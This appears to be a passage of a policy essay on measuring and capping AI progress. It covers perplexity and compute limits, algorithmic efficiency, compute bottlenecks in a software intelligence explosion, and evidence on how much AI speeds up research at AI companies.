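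A limit on perplexity would count better algorithms and data as well as more chips, but perplexity measures only the first stage of training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, even though reasoning training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all that progress. Scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens and which test text it uses. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check how companies use their chips and that the government adjust the limits according to tests of what the models can do. That seems better than relying on either measure alone, since chip use is hard to hide and the tests would show when a limit had stopped working.

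### Measurements that would improve forecasts

How long any of these limits would last depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve at a fixed amount of compute. That rate was also the largest unknown in Tadepalli's simulations of an intelligence explosion, so measuring it better would probably improve forecasts more than anything else.

Much of this work is cheap. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate far beyond their small LSTM runs. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would take only about 700 GPU-hours at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3, or $1,400 at $2 an hour. LSTMs run much less efficiently and would need many trial runs to find good settings, but a university or foundation could afford even 100 times that cost. Researchers could train old and new designs at several scales, with old and new data. Only AI companies can run the largest comparisons and test their unpublished methods.

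Forecasters also need to know how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows how sensitive forecasts are to this number. At an elasticity of 0.83, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the same formula gives a limit of 4-fold at 0.67 and about 1,000-fold at 0.91. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's guess about research compute with data even if no government ever set a cap.

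It would also help to know how much AI already speeds up research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* bases its estimate of the initial speed-up partly on surveys of AI researchers, which are unreliable. METR (2026) criticised one that Anthropic used in a risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in METR's later study, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the 1.9-fold acceleration in the company's benchmark scores. Faster work on individual tasks needn't speed up the whole company equally, but the gap is wide enough that forecasts shouldn't rest on researchers' self-reports. A company could instead randomly assign AI tools of different strength to research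 teams and compare what they achieve over several months.

Outside evaluators with access like METR's could check such a trial, but publishing the results is harder. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both concerns apply more to methods than to totals. Companies could publish how much compute they use for research and how fast their models improve, and show the methods only to evaluators. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government and the public to have more information about automated AI research, and argue that this kind of preparation is worthwhile even if limits on AI prove unnecessary.
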